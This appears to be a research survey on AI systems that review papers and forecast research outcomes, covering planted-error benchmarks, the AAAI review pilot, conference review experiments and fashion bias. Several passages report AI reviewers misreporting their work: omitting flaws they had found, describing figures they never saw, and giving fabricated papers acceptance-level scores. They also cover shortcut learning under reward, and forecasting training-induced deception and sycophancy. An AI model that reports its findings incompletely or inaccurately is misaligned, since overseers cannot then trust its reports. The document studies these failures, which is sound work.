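In a sample of 48 papers, reviews of the original and of a harmlessly edited version shared only about 27% to 57% of their points, depending on the system. These figures are rough, because another model matched the points and was right 78% of the time. Still, spelling and layout apparently influenced which criticisms a paper received, and breaking its logic had no measurable effect beyond that of harmless edits.

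Some of the flaws were subtle. One edit changed a claim of outperforming text-only baselines and earlier speech models into a claim of outperforming "all existing models", which a busy human reviewer might also miss. The models tested, such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, are also old now. But newer systems didn't do much better when *ProReviewer* (2026) tested them on 115 of the flawed papers. The best mentioned 27% of the flaws.

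Contradictions within a paper should be easier to catch, because the paper still contains the correct statement. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) planted 145 errors in 55 ICLR submissions, including mismatched numbers, reversed conclusions and sentences that misdescribed a figure. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral Large, found 12% of them. Telling the models to cross-check the paper's claims raised this to 22%. When given the figures, they found fewer errors and gave higher scores. Their reviews also often contained false statements, and half of the reviews written without access to the figures described them anyway.

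### The AAAI pilot

Purpose-built systems with stronger models catch far more errors. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). All 22,977 papers in full review received a clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones, for less than $1 each. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations.

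The system examined each paper in five stages, with a Python interpreter for checking calculations and a search tool for finding earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. To test the system, Biswas and colleagues planted 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference and compared it with a single request for a review:

| Kind of planted error | Single request | Specialised stage | Final review |
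|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 52% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 67% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 53% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 61% | 64% |

The system also dropped some errors it had already found. In the row for significance, the specialised stage noticed 53% of the errors, but the final review mentioned only 45%. *ProReviewer* reports the same problem. Its system recorded some flaws in its working log but left them out of the review. A developer who reads only the final text would conclude that the model hadn't seen them.

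Biswas and colleagues didn't run the system on unedited copies to count false alarms. They surveyed authors and committee members, who rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for finding technical errors, on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents also thought the AI reviews were somewhat more likely to contain technical errors of their own. The survey was voluntary, so the respondents may not be typical.

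### Reviewers that run code and check equations

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in machine learning and half in astrophysics. To measure false alarms, they also had each reviewer read an unedited copy. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant. Some misreported a cited paper, some made numbers inconsistent and some broke an equation. The rest were general problems, such as a method that didn't match the results.

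Their own system, Skepthical, always retrieves the cited papers, checks equations with algebra software and checks numbers by running code. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could do all of this but didn't have to. Some reviewers received a one-sentence request for a referee report and others received detailed instructions for checking a paper. These are the detection rates for eight of the reviewers on the machine-learning papers:

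| Reviewer | Instructions | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Detailed | 58% | 91% | 91% | 84% | 81% |
| Skepthical | Built in | 53% | 91% | 78% | 84% | 77% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7) | Detailed | 60% | 87% | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Detailed | 58% | 84% | 78% | 69% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | One sentence | 29% | 80% | 78% | 69% | 64% |
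| Claude Opus 4.7 | One sentence | 13% | 56% | 40% | 67% | 44% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7) | One sentence | 16% | 42% | 24% | 56% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One sentence | 0% | 4% | 11% | 29% | 11% |

Developers have since released stronger models, so the top figures are probably already out of date. The effect of the instructions may last longer. Claude Code had the same model and tools in both of its rows, yet detailed instructions more than doubled its detection rate. Zubeldia and colleagues found that, on the astrophysics papers, it wrote 21 checking scripts when given the detailed instructions and none when given the single sentence. An AI judge may be able to check a paper but not do so unless asked.

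Opus 4.7 did about as well on the machine-learning papers without tools as with them. On the astrophysics papers, where there was more to calculate, tools raised its detection of numerical errors by 12 percentage points and of mathematical errors by 16.

False alarms were fairly rare overall. On the unedited machine-learning papers, an automated check classified 4% of Skepthical's complaints as clearly false, compared with 13% for GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions. Complaints about mathematics were much less reliable. Across the leading systems, 67% were false on the machine-learning papers and 30% on the astrophysics papers.

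### Errors that authors admitted

Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones because inserting them can disturb the surrounding text. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) instead uses real errors. Its benchmark, SPOT, contains 83 published papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. Of the 91 errors, 37 were in equations or proofs, 27 were duplicated images and 18 were mismatches between text, tables and figures. Only four involved statistics and two involved the design of an experiment.

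The best model in 2025, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the errors. Only 6% of the problems it reported matched a known error. A genuine error that wasn't already known would count as a false alarm, but Son and colleagues considered such cases very unlikely.

Results on proofs were much better a year later. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested two systems on the 29 proof errors in SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 in a single pass. Google's tool, which divides a paper into sections and spends more computing time on the difficult ones, found 26. Their grader accepted any logically equivalent description of an error, while Son and colleagues used a stricter one. Some of the improvement over 2025 therefore comes from the grading, but this doesn't affect the comparison between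 the two systems.

Jayaram and colleagues didn't report how many false alarms there were in this test, but they had offered an earlier version of the tool to authors at two conferences. At ICML, 35% of the authors who answered a survey said it had found a significant theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix. Only 65% said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual, and one of the most common complaints was that it marked correct proofs as wrong.

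In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested one system on both planted and real errors. The system, built on Claude Sonnet 4, reads a paper three times before writing a review. They planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 conference papers and graded each by how closely it was connected to a main claim. When the system wrote four reviews per paper, at least one review caught the error in more than 70% of the cases where the error contradicted a main claim. The system was generally better at catching errors that were more closely connected to a main claim.

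When the same system reviewed papers that their authors had withdrawn, it raised a concern similar to the stated reason in only 26% of cases and matched the reason exactly in 16%. Part of the drop may be due to the subject matter, since most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics. But a benchmark of planted errors can evidently make a reviewer look much better than it is at catching real ones.

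### Noticing a flaw and scoring the paper highly anyway

The tests with the highest detection rates measured whether a review mentioned the error, not whether the error affected the score. A developer who uses the score as a reward therefore can't assume it reflects the problems identified in the review. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that AI reviewers often gave papers with fabricated results scores high enough for acceptance, even after raising concerns about the papers' integrity.

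In Alharbi's comparison, AI reviewers' scores had little connection with paper quality. Human reviewers gave clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 out of 10 and clearly accepted ones 6.8. When two AI models read the same papers without figures, their averages stayed between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group, so any faults their reviews mentioned hardly affected the scores. Both models are fairly old, and nobody seems to have repeated this comparison with the AI reviewers that now catch most planted errors.

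Deducting points for every criticism is unreliable because many criticisms are wrong. *PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho et al., 2026) collected about 23,000 criticisms of 989 ICLR submissions, some from human reviewers and some from an AI model. GPT-5.4 judged that 45% rested on a false premise or one it couldn't confirm, and that another 28% were valid but didn't threaten a main claim. That leaves 27% that should have affected a verdict on soundness. GPT-5.4's judgements agreed with those of three experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

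Ryu and colleagues used these labels to train a small reviewer without any reference to human scores. Its reward combines precision, the share of its criticisms that are valid and serious, with recall, the share of the known serious problems that it covers:

reward = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If half of the model's criticisms are valid and serious and they cover 30% of the known problems, the reward is 0.375. A confident tone or praise for an exciting topic doesn't directly raise the reward. The trained model outperformed several leading models on held-out ICLR papers. But the known problems are only those that human reviewers or GPT-5.2 had raised, so during training the model gets no credit for recall when it finds a problem they all missed.

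A reviewer also has to tell serious flaws from trivial ones. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The AI reviewers could read the papers' code where it was available. GPT-5.2 scored 60% on a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, compared with 48% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. But the AI reviewers' main weaknesses included exaggerating minor issues, poorly understanding methods in specialised fields and losing track of long papers.

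Adding more AI reviewers may not help catch many more errors. Kim and colleagues found that criticisms from different AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of comparisons, compared with 3% for human reviewers. If AI reviewers notice the same things, they probably also miss many of the same things.

### Checks for empirical alignment papers

In an invented example, researchers train small models to pursue a hidden goal and report that a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, detects the goal 95% of the time. An AI reviewer with the code and data could rerun the probe, look for test examples that leaked into the training set, and see whether the result holds with other random seeds. It could also check whether the researchers tuned the competing methods as much as the probe. A statistical check might be the most useful, because if 95% means 19 out of 20 models, the true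 detection rate could plausibly be as low as 75%.

There is some evidence that running a paper's code helps people review it. *FactReview* (2026) is a system that runs the code to test the paper's claims. In a study of 36 papers, reviewers who used it identified 9.4 issues per paper, while reviewers without it identified 5.6 and took almost four times as long. Finding more issues is an improvement only if the extra ones are real and important.

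These checks can establish that the probe works on the models in the study. But the code and data contain no evidence about whether a goal planted on purpose in a small model resembles one that a large model might acquire during ordinary training. Zubeldia and colleagues excluded questions about missing controls, the adequacy of experiments and interpretation from their benchmark because these generally lack a clear right answer. In the AAAI survey, the most common complaint about the AI reviews was that they judged novelty, significance and impact poorly.

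*Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes testing whether reviewers can identify what a paper's code supports. For example, if the code shows that a probe found planted goals, a good reviewer would accept that result but question any claim that probes can find hidden goals in general. To judge the general claim, the reviewer has to rely on its own sense of what is plausible, which may depend heavily on which theories were popular in its training data.

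## Research ideas scored before and after the experiments

In TASTE, Baig and colleagues couldn't check the researchers' preferences against results, because nobody carried out the proposals. A team at Stanford University did carry out a set of ideas about prompting, the design of instructions that make language models perform better. Experts reviewed the ideas before the experiments, and a second panel reviewed the finished projects.

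### AI ideas that looked more novel

In the first study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 language-processing researchers to write one idea each. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, wrote ideas on the same seven topics, which included coding, safety and social bias. It generated 4,000 candidates per topic, only about 200 of them distinct, and ranked them by comparing pairs. One of the experimenters also picked a separate set of 49 from the agent's ideas.

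Si and his colleagues tried to stop style from influencing the reviews. Every proposal followed the same template, and a language model rewrote them all in one style. In a small test, experts who then tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right only half the time. But the AI proposals were longer, averaging 1,186 words against 902 for the human ones.

The 79 reviewers wrote 298 blind reviews. On a ten-point scale, they gave the agent's top-ranked ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. Novelty was the only advantage of those AI ideas that held up in all three statistical analyses. The human ideas may not have been the researchers' best, since 37 of the 49 writers came up with theirs on the spot.

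Reviewers' overall scores closely followed their scores for excitement (a correlation of 0.85) and novelty (0.73), but barely correlated with feasibility (0.10). When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to find the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed with the sorting only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best AI judge, the agent's own ranker, agreed with reviewers 53% of the time. The same ranker had picked the accepted paper from pairs of conference submissions 71% of the time, but that skill helped little with new ideas.

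### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out one idea, 19 of the human ones and 24 of the AI ones. Each researcher chose a topic and received a random idea within it. They spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a four-page paper. Then 58 reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

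| Criterion | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after | Extra fall for AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 1.35 |

The AI ideas' scores fell most on the overall rating (1.98 points) and effectiveness (1.88). On all four criteria, they fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores. The human ideas ended with higher scores on every criterion, but with only 43 projects, that lead could be due to chance. On the reviewers' effectiveness scale, a 3 meant that a method was mostly on par with existing ones and a 5 meant mixed results, so the typical AI idea improved performance little or not at all.

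Scores given before the experiments barely predicted the scores given afterwards. The correlation between the two overall scores was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. For the excitement scores of AI ideas, it was −0.32. With so few projects, all three correlations are consistent with no relationship, and disagreement between reviewers would make any real relationship look weaker.

### Why the AI ideas lost more

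Attractive wording may explain some of the drop. The shared style removed differences in tone but left impressive names in place. In the first study, an AI idea about translation and rare languages called "Linguistic Pivot Constellation" scored 6.7 overall, while a human idea on the same topic with the plainer title "Translation with LLMs through Prompting with Long-Form Context" scored 4. A reviewer couldn't work out how to calculate the weighted sum in the AI idea's "Constellation Formation" step. The proposal's phrasing mattered less once someone else had run the experiments and written the paper. But nobody tested the same idea under both a plain and an impressive name, so the size of this effect is unknown.

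Infeasible plans explain little of why the AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores after the experiments. Six of the AI ideas called for experts or native speakers to rate a model's output, and the researchers who ran the experiments replaced all of these studies with automatic scoring. For one idea, the promised study with native speakers was a major reason for the high excitement score, and a later reviewer criticised its absence. But when Si and colleagues removed the six ideas, the AI ideas' extra fall was slightly larger on every criterion.

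There is also little sign that the researchers carried out the AI ideas badly. Reviewers gave the two groups of projects the same average score for code quality and almost the same score for faithfulness to the original idea. In both groups, the researchers made about three changes per project, all to experimental details such as datasets or evaluation metrics. Researchers with AI ideas did spend less time on their projects, 94 hours compared with 113 for the other group, but they were somewhat more familiar with their topics.

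Luck probably explains a fair share of the gap. Before the experiments, the 24 AI ideas scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness, above the averages of 5.48 for the agent's top-ranked ideas and 5.57 for those picked by a person. The 19 human ideas scored 4.83, below their full group's average of 5.10. Scores that are high partly by chance tend to fall on a second review. Starting from 5.48 and 5.10 instead shrinks the AI ideas' extra fall in effectiveness from 1.83 points to about 1.0.

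The reviewers' comments point to a more basic explanation for the rest. Before the experiments, many reviewers assumed that the method would work. One wrote of an AI idea: "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Afterwards, almost all of them considered the results, and they also noticed missing baselines and high computing costs that they had overlooked in the proposals. A simple way to put this is

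expected value = chance that the idea works × value if it works

An idea worth 8 points if it works, with a 20% chance of working, has an expected value of 1.6, while one worth 5 points with a 60% chance has an expected value of 3. A reviewer who assumes both will work will prefer the first. Any judge that reads only proposals, human or AI, can make this mistake, and training an idea generator on such a judge's scores would not penalize ideas that sound exciting but fail.

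Newer AI systems can do better when they test their ideas. In Anthropic's August 2026 study of known alignment failures, the agents that outperformed 28 researchers did no better when they started from human ideas. Proposals written without experiments still seem to have the old weakness. *IdeaTaste* compared proposals from six recent models with researchers' 2026 papers. Experts gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas no human paper shared, which suggests these were mostly weak directions rather than neglected opportunities.

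### Training a model to predict the winner

If proposals are hard to judge because they lack results, a model could learn to predict those results. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built a dataset of pairs of methods, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, that had been tested on the same benchmarks. They took both methods in a pair from the results of a single conference paper, because different papers may use different settings. Each pair was compared on at least three benchmarks, and the label was the method that did better on most of them.

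A language model summarised each method without its results. Papers often describe competing methods briefly and perhaps unfairly, so for those the model drew on the papers that introduced them. There were 6,000 pairs of methods for training and 1,585 for testing, and people checked the test pairs. Each test pair included at least one method published after the training cutoff of the base model, GPT-4.1.

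The finished system searched for related earlier papers and then predicted the winner. It was right on 77% of the test pairs, compared with about 52% for GPT-4.1 with the same search but no special training. As in the main test of Scientific Judge, a prediction counted only if it was correct with the two ideas shown in both orders, so guessing would score 25%.

Twenty-five language-processing researchers predicted the winners of 45 harder pairs, with five voting on each pair. The majority was right on 48.9% of the pairs and the system on 64.4%. Counting only the best researcher on each topic, chosen after the answers were known, raised the human score to 60.0%. The system got only seven more pairs right than the majority, which could be chance, but the researchers' score is further evidence that people find it very hard to predict results from descriptions.

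Wen, Si and colleagues also tested the system on 33 comparisons from the then-unpublished Stanford execution projects. It got 21 right, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. Each comparison was between a new idea and an existing method, so if most of the new ideas lost, always choosing the existing method would also score well.

### Does the model rely on surface cues?

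A model could predict winners by favouring new or complicated methods. To test for this, Wen, Si and colleagues compared its accuracy on pairs where the winner had a given trait, such as being newer, with its accuracy on pairs where the loser had it. A model that always chose the newer method would score 100% on the first group and zero on the second.

The system's accuracy depended very little on which method was newer. The system slightly favoured longer descriptions. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing method's description had little effect. The system was right 79.7% of the time when the winner used more advanced mathematics and 73.8% of the time when the loser did. Mathematical complexity misled the human experts more often.

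A language model then suggested hundreds of other possible cues, of which 289 were usable. Average accuracy was 81.3% when the cue pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it didn't. One of the larger gaps, 81.6% against 61.2%, was for methods described as novel conceptual frameworks. This gap may be justified, because a good forecaster would favour such methods if they win more often. But if developers use the forecasts as a reward, a generator could learn to describe every idea as a new framework.

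A follow-up shows how a model can learn such a shortcut. For *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards. After training, a small Qwen3 model picked the winner 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. On newer benchmarks outside language processing, its accuracy fell to 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5's. Guessing would again score 25%.

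Mule and colleagues also trained versions that had to explain their choices. One version's explanations became shorter during training, and it often wrote little more than that a method was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. Most of the trained versions favoured newer methods on the easiest pairs. Newer methods on a leaderboard are often stronger, so training rewards this preference, but a judge that has it could mistake novelty for quality in work that has no leaderboard.

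### Published results and fresh experiments

Scientific Judge learned to predict citation counts, which depend on how many people notice a paper. Training an evaluator on real outcomes, such as benchmark results, avoids this problem because the outcomes themselves don't depend on a paper's popularity. But popularity can still affect which results appear in the training data.

Suppose 40 teams try a popular technique that makes no difference. By luck, ten see an improvement and publish, and the other 30 drop the project. Four teams try an unpopular technique that is equally useless, and one publishes. The literature now contains ten successes for the popular technique, one for the unpopular technique and no failures. A model trained on these papers would learn to predict success for both, with more evidence for the popular one.

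Running new experiments and keeping all the results avoids this filter. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose and make changes to programs for eight machine-learning tasks, such as predicting taxi fares. Half the requests were for changes that would improve the program's score, and half were for changes that would worsen it. The researchers kept 269 results. Five models then predicted each new score from the code and a description of the change.

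The best, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of the change correctly for 82% of the ideas. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49, which means that they accounted for about half of the variation in the results. Under a simple model with normally distributed results, choosing the idea that the forecaster ranks highest gives, on average,

share of the best idea's gain = √R² = √0.49 = 0.7

where both gains are measured from the average idea. The weakest model, Kimi K3, would get 36% of the gain. All five models underestimated large effects. On average, they were no more optimistic about their own ideas than other models were, so Bansal and colleagues found no sign of self-preference.

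Forecasts also improve with experience of the same kind of experiment. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tested 13 models on more than 2,600 records of real AI experiments. It found that giving a model knowledge drawn from earlier experiments could improve its ranking of new ones more than switching to another model or allowing more reasoning. This is a reason to use judges that learn from an organisation's own results, including its unpublished failures.

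A forecaster's confidence should also indicate which results it can predict. *SciPredict* (2026) tested models on 405 recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. The models' accuracy was about 20% regardless of their confidence. Human experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. A developer could therefore use the experts' confidence, but not the models', to decide which experiments to skip.

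### Forecasting misalignment from training data

Researchers have already applied result forecasting to alignment. Training a model on data with a narrow flaw, such as bad advice in one field, sometimes makes it misbehave much more widely. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ask whether an AI system can predict this from the data before anyone trains the model. Their benchmark has more than 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy.

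Forecasters are scored by AUROC, the probability that a forecaster gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case where the failure appeared than to one where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. Leading models given only the question and some of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

A forecaster that split the problem into parts scored 0.80, although it was predicting the behaviour of stronger models and the effects of datasets it hadn't seen. One AI model searched the dataset for harmful patterns and wrote a report, and another rated how strongly and how broadly those patterns would push a model towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical model combined these two ratings with how common the failure usually was and how often the target model already showed it. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.785 when given the same four numbers, though its probabilities were less accurate. Most of the improvement in ranking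 therefore seems to have come from knowing which factors to measure.

The forecasts cover answers to multiple-choice questions, not misbehaviour in real use. In one question, a user wants to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and the misaligned answer is to praise the plan. Chen, Lee and colleagues used the forecaster to help remove suspicious examples from a real training dataset. Training on the filtered data added the least misalignment on the multiple-choice test for all four models, with one tie. In longer audits of GPT-4.1, the advantage over the unfiltered data was within the margin of error. A judge trained on these labels would learn to predict test results, and someone would still have to decide how well those results reflect real behaviour.

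### Likely to succeed, worth running

Even a perfect forecaster wouldn't know which results matter. The pairs in these datasets come with a goal, and the label records only which method achieved it better. A judge trained on these labels could correctly prefer a method that raises a benchmark score by half a point, even if the benchmark is no longer useful. It also couldn't be trained this way on conceptual research that has no measurable outcome.

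Rewarding likely success could also make research duller. The information an experiment is expected to provide is the entropy of its possible outcomes, the same measure Wen, Qiu and colleagues used for the variety of their agents' ideas. An experiment with an even chance of success provides 1 bit, while one with a 95% chance provides only 0.29. Jaffe and Sherburn treat prediction as a means to good research taste, because a researcher who can predict an experiment's outcome can skip it and use the computing time for one that is uncertain. Developers could use the same forecaster to reward either ideas that will probably work or experiments that will settle a question, so they have to choose. Rewarding experiments that settle a question is usually more useful to a safety team that wants to know whether a monitor fails.

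The forum post *can frontier models autocomplete safety research* describes a test of whether models can propose the right experiments. Seven models received the main finding of an alignment paper and proposed up to 64 follow-up experiments. For one of the four papers, the models together proposed all eight experiments that the researchers had reported. For another, on misalignment that appears only under certain conditions, they proposed two of seven. The stronger Fable 5 did no better than Sonnet 4.6.

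The test is small, an AI model decided which proposals matched the experiments the researchers ran, and a good proposal counted as a miss if they hadn't run it. One commenter also doubts that many papers have follow-ups a reader could be expected to guess. Still, even a perfectly accurate forecaster could not have evaluated the five experiments that no model proposed for that paper, because it would never have received them.

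## How far human reviewers and the alignment field follow fashion

Developers train AI judges on human judgements and usually test them against other human judgements, so a judge that favours the same fashionable work as people do can look accurate. Machine-learning conferences offer the best evidence on how people review, because some have run experiments on their own reviewers and ICLR publishes its review scores.

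### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has twice sent a random tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as program chairs in 2014 and revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues describe the second, from 2021, in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). They recruited twice the usual number of reviewers for each selected paper, split them at random between two copies, and assigned each copy a different area chair. The reviewers didn't know about the experiment, but the papers' authors did and had to answer each set of reviews separately.

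| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the experiment | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 | 203 |
| Share of decisions that differed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |

If two committees each accept a share *a* of papers at random, they will disagree on

2 × a × (1 − a)

of them. In 2021 the committees accepted 22.7% on average, which gives 35.1%. The real committees did better than that, but not by a wide margin.

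The 23% disagreement rate is low mainly because both committees rejected most of the papers. The 2021 committees made 401 acceptances in total, and in 203 of those cases the other committee rejected the same paper. About half of the conference's program would therefore have changed with different reviewers, as in 2014.

Area chairs answered a survey about 99 of the 203 disputed papers, and in 48% of their answers they said that the paper could have gone either way. In other cases one committee had found a faulty proof or closely related earlier work that the other had missed.

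The committees agreed least about which papers deserved special attention. One picked 29 papers for talks or "spotlights" and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that these choices also depend on how much a paper would interest a broad audience, and judging that may be more subjective than scoring the paper.

There is no clear sign that reviewing has become more random since then. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used public scores to simulate a second committee for each ICLR from 2017 to 2025 and estimated that the two committees would disagree on 20–25% of papers, with no robust trend. The method probably underestimates disagreement. In a check against the NeurIPS experiment, excluding withdrawn papers, it predicted 21.9%, while the actual figure was 26.6%.

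Randomness of this kind is different from fashion bias, and these experiments can't detect a fashion that both committees share. Cortes and Lawrence make a similar point with committees that accept papers for having many references, which would be consistent and wrong. Their model of the 2014 scores has the same limitation. It splits each score into three parts:

score = what reviewers share + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of the paper

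After adjusting for reviewers' leniency, about half of the variation in scores was shared among reviewers and about half was particular to each reviewer. Cortes and Lawrence call the shared part objective quality, but it would also include any enthusiasm that most reviewers had in common.

They also argue that inconsistent reviewing mistakes may be preferable to consistent ones, because no type of paper then loses every time. Suppose an unfashionable but sound paper has a 30% chance of being accepted by each new committee. After three submissions, its chance of acceptance is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A single AI judge biased against the topic could reject it all three times, and copies of that judge at other venues would do the same.

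### What the scores predicted

By 2021, seven years after the conference where the first experiment took place, Cortes and Lawrence could compare reviewers' ratings with the citations the papers had since received. They used the logarithm of the citation count so that a few heavily cited papers wouldn't dominate the comparison.

| What reviewers rated in 2014 | Papers | Correlation with citations |
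|---|---|---|
| Quality | 414 accepted | 0.05 |
| Quality | 680 rejected, later found elsewhere | 0.22 |
| Potential for major impact | 414 accepted | 0.16 |
| Confidence in their own review | 414 accepted | 0.25 |

Among accepted papers, the quality score was practically useless for predicting later citations. It predicted them somewhat better among rejected papers, so Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at spotting weak papers and poor at spotting strong ones. Even so, the most cited rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

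This is partly a statistical effect, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores tends to weaken a correlation. In a newer sample of 126 papers, *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.57 between human review scores and citations, compared with 0.38 for the best of its AI reviewing methods. So the 2014 result doesn't show that human scores are useless for predicting citations in general, or that the reviewers misjudged soundness, since citations are a very weak guide to soundness.

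The best predictor in the table is odd because it is the reviewers' rating of their own confidence. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident about a paper and also attracts more citations to it.

The rating for potential impact is also the closest these experiments come to testing how reviewers treat unconventional work. Reviewers marked whether a paper was different enough from typical submissions to have a major impact on part of the community. They scored quality separately, so they could flag a flawed paper that might open a new direction. The two committees' ratings had a correlation of 0.27 on this question and 0.55 on quality. Reviewers apparently agreed much less about which papers were usefully different than about which were good, although yes-or-no answers also carry less information than scores, which can lower the correlation. An AI judge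 trained to predict the average reviewer would learn rather little about originality from such data.

### Meaningless equations and irrelevant brain scans

Only an experiment can show that a surface feature changes a reader's opinion. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) recruited 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research. Each read two published abstracts, one about food sharing among foragers and the other about how a criminal record affects job applications. One abstract, chosen at random, ended with an added sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times, which made no sense in either abstract. Participants rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

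| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

This is close to a direct measurement of fashion bias, because the equation made the abstract look more technical but added nothing to the research. If anything, a nonsensical sentence should have lowered the rating. Experience of reading research didn't protect people from the effect, which was at least as strong among those who had read more than 100 reports. Training in a technical field may have protected them, but the margin of error for that group is about 4.6 points either way, so the equation could still have had a small effect on their ratings.

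Nobody seems to have repeated Eriksson's experiment directly. The participants were also online workers, most with a master's degree, who received 50 cents for about five minutes' work. Conference reviewers have more time and more at stake.

Better evidence comes from a related effect that several teams have tested. In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues found that irrelevant neuroscience made poor explanations of psychological findings more satisfying to novices and students, but not to experts. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) repeated the test in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect*, a preregistered study of 430 people, from school-leavers to professors of neuroscience. Participants might read, for example, an explanation of why people tend to assume that others share their knowledge. The good version said that people have trouble taking another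 point of view, while the bad one restated the finding. Some participants also read that brain scans had traced the tendency to circuits in the frontal lobe.

People at every level of expertise preferred the good explanations, though by a surprisingly small margin. Adding neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. But in a classroom exercise that used a single explanation with 887 biology and biochemistry students, the good version scored higher without the neuroscience (0.83, on a scale from −2 to 2) than with it (0.28). Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments that also found a mild effect on laypeople.

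An influential 2008 study found that a brain image made an article more credible. In *On the (non) persuasive power of a brain image*, Michael, Newman and colleagues repeated the study in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people, combined the results with the original data and concluded that the image had little or no influence.

The finding that has held up best is that technical-sounding text can impress people who can't assess it. Alignment researchers would probably notice a meaningless equation, but they may be easier to impress with a theorem from a branch of mathematics they don't know, or an analogy from neuroscience or economics. The field borrows from many disciplines, so most reviewers will be laypeople for some of what they read.

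### Whether complex wording still pays

Before 2023, authors had to work to produce elaborate academic prose, a surface feature that language models can now generate from a prompt. Zheng's September 2026 study found that AI reviewers still rewarded long general words. Zheng also examined whether human reviewers had changed their habits, using 32,638 ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2025 and 124,615 human reviews.

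A simple comparison across years can't answer the question. If complex abstracts no longer get higher scores, the reviewers may have changed their taste, or the papers with complex abstracts may have become worse. Zheng separates the two with a fixed rater. One family of AI models had reviewed papers from all eight years between February and April 2025 with the same prompt. Its taste couldn't have changed between the 2018 papers and the 2025 papers, so any change in how strongly its scores follow complex wording must come from the papers. In simplified form:

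change for human reviewers = effect of changing papers + change in taste

change for the fixed rater = effect of changing papers

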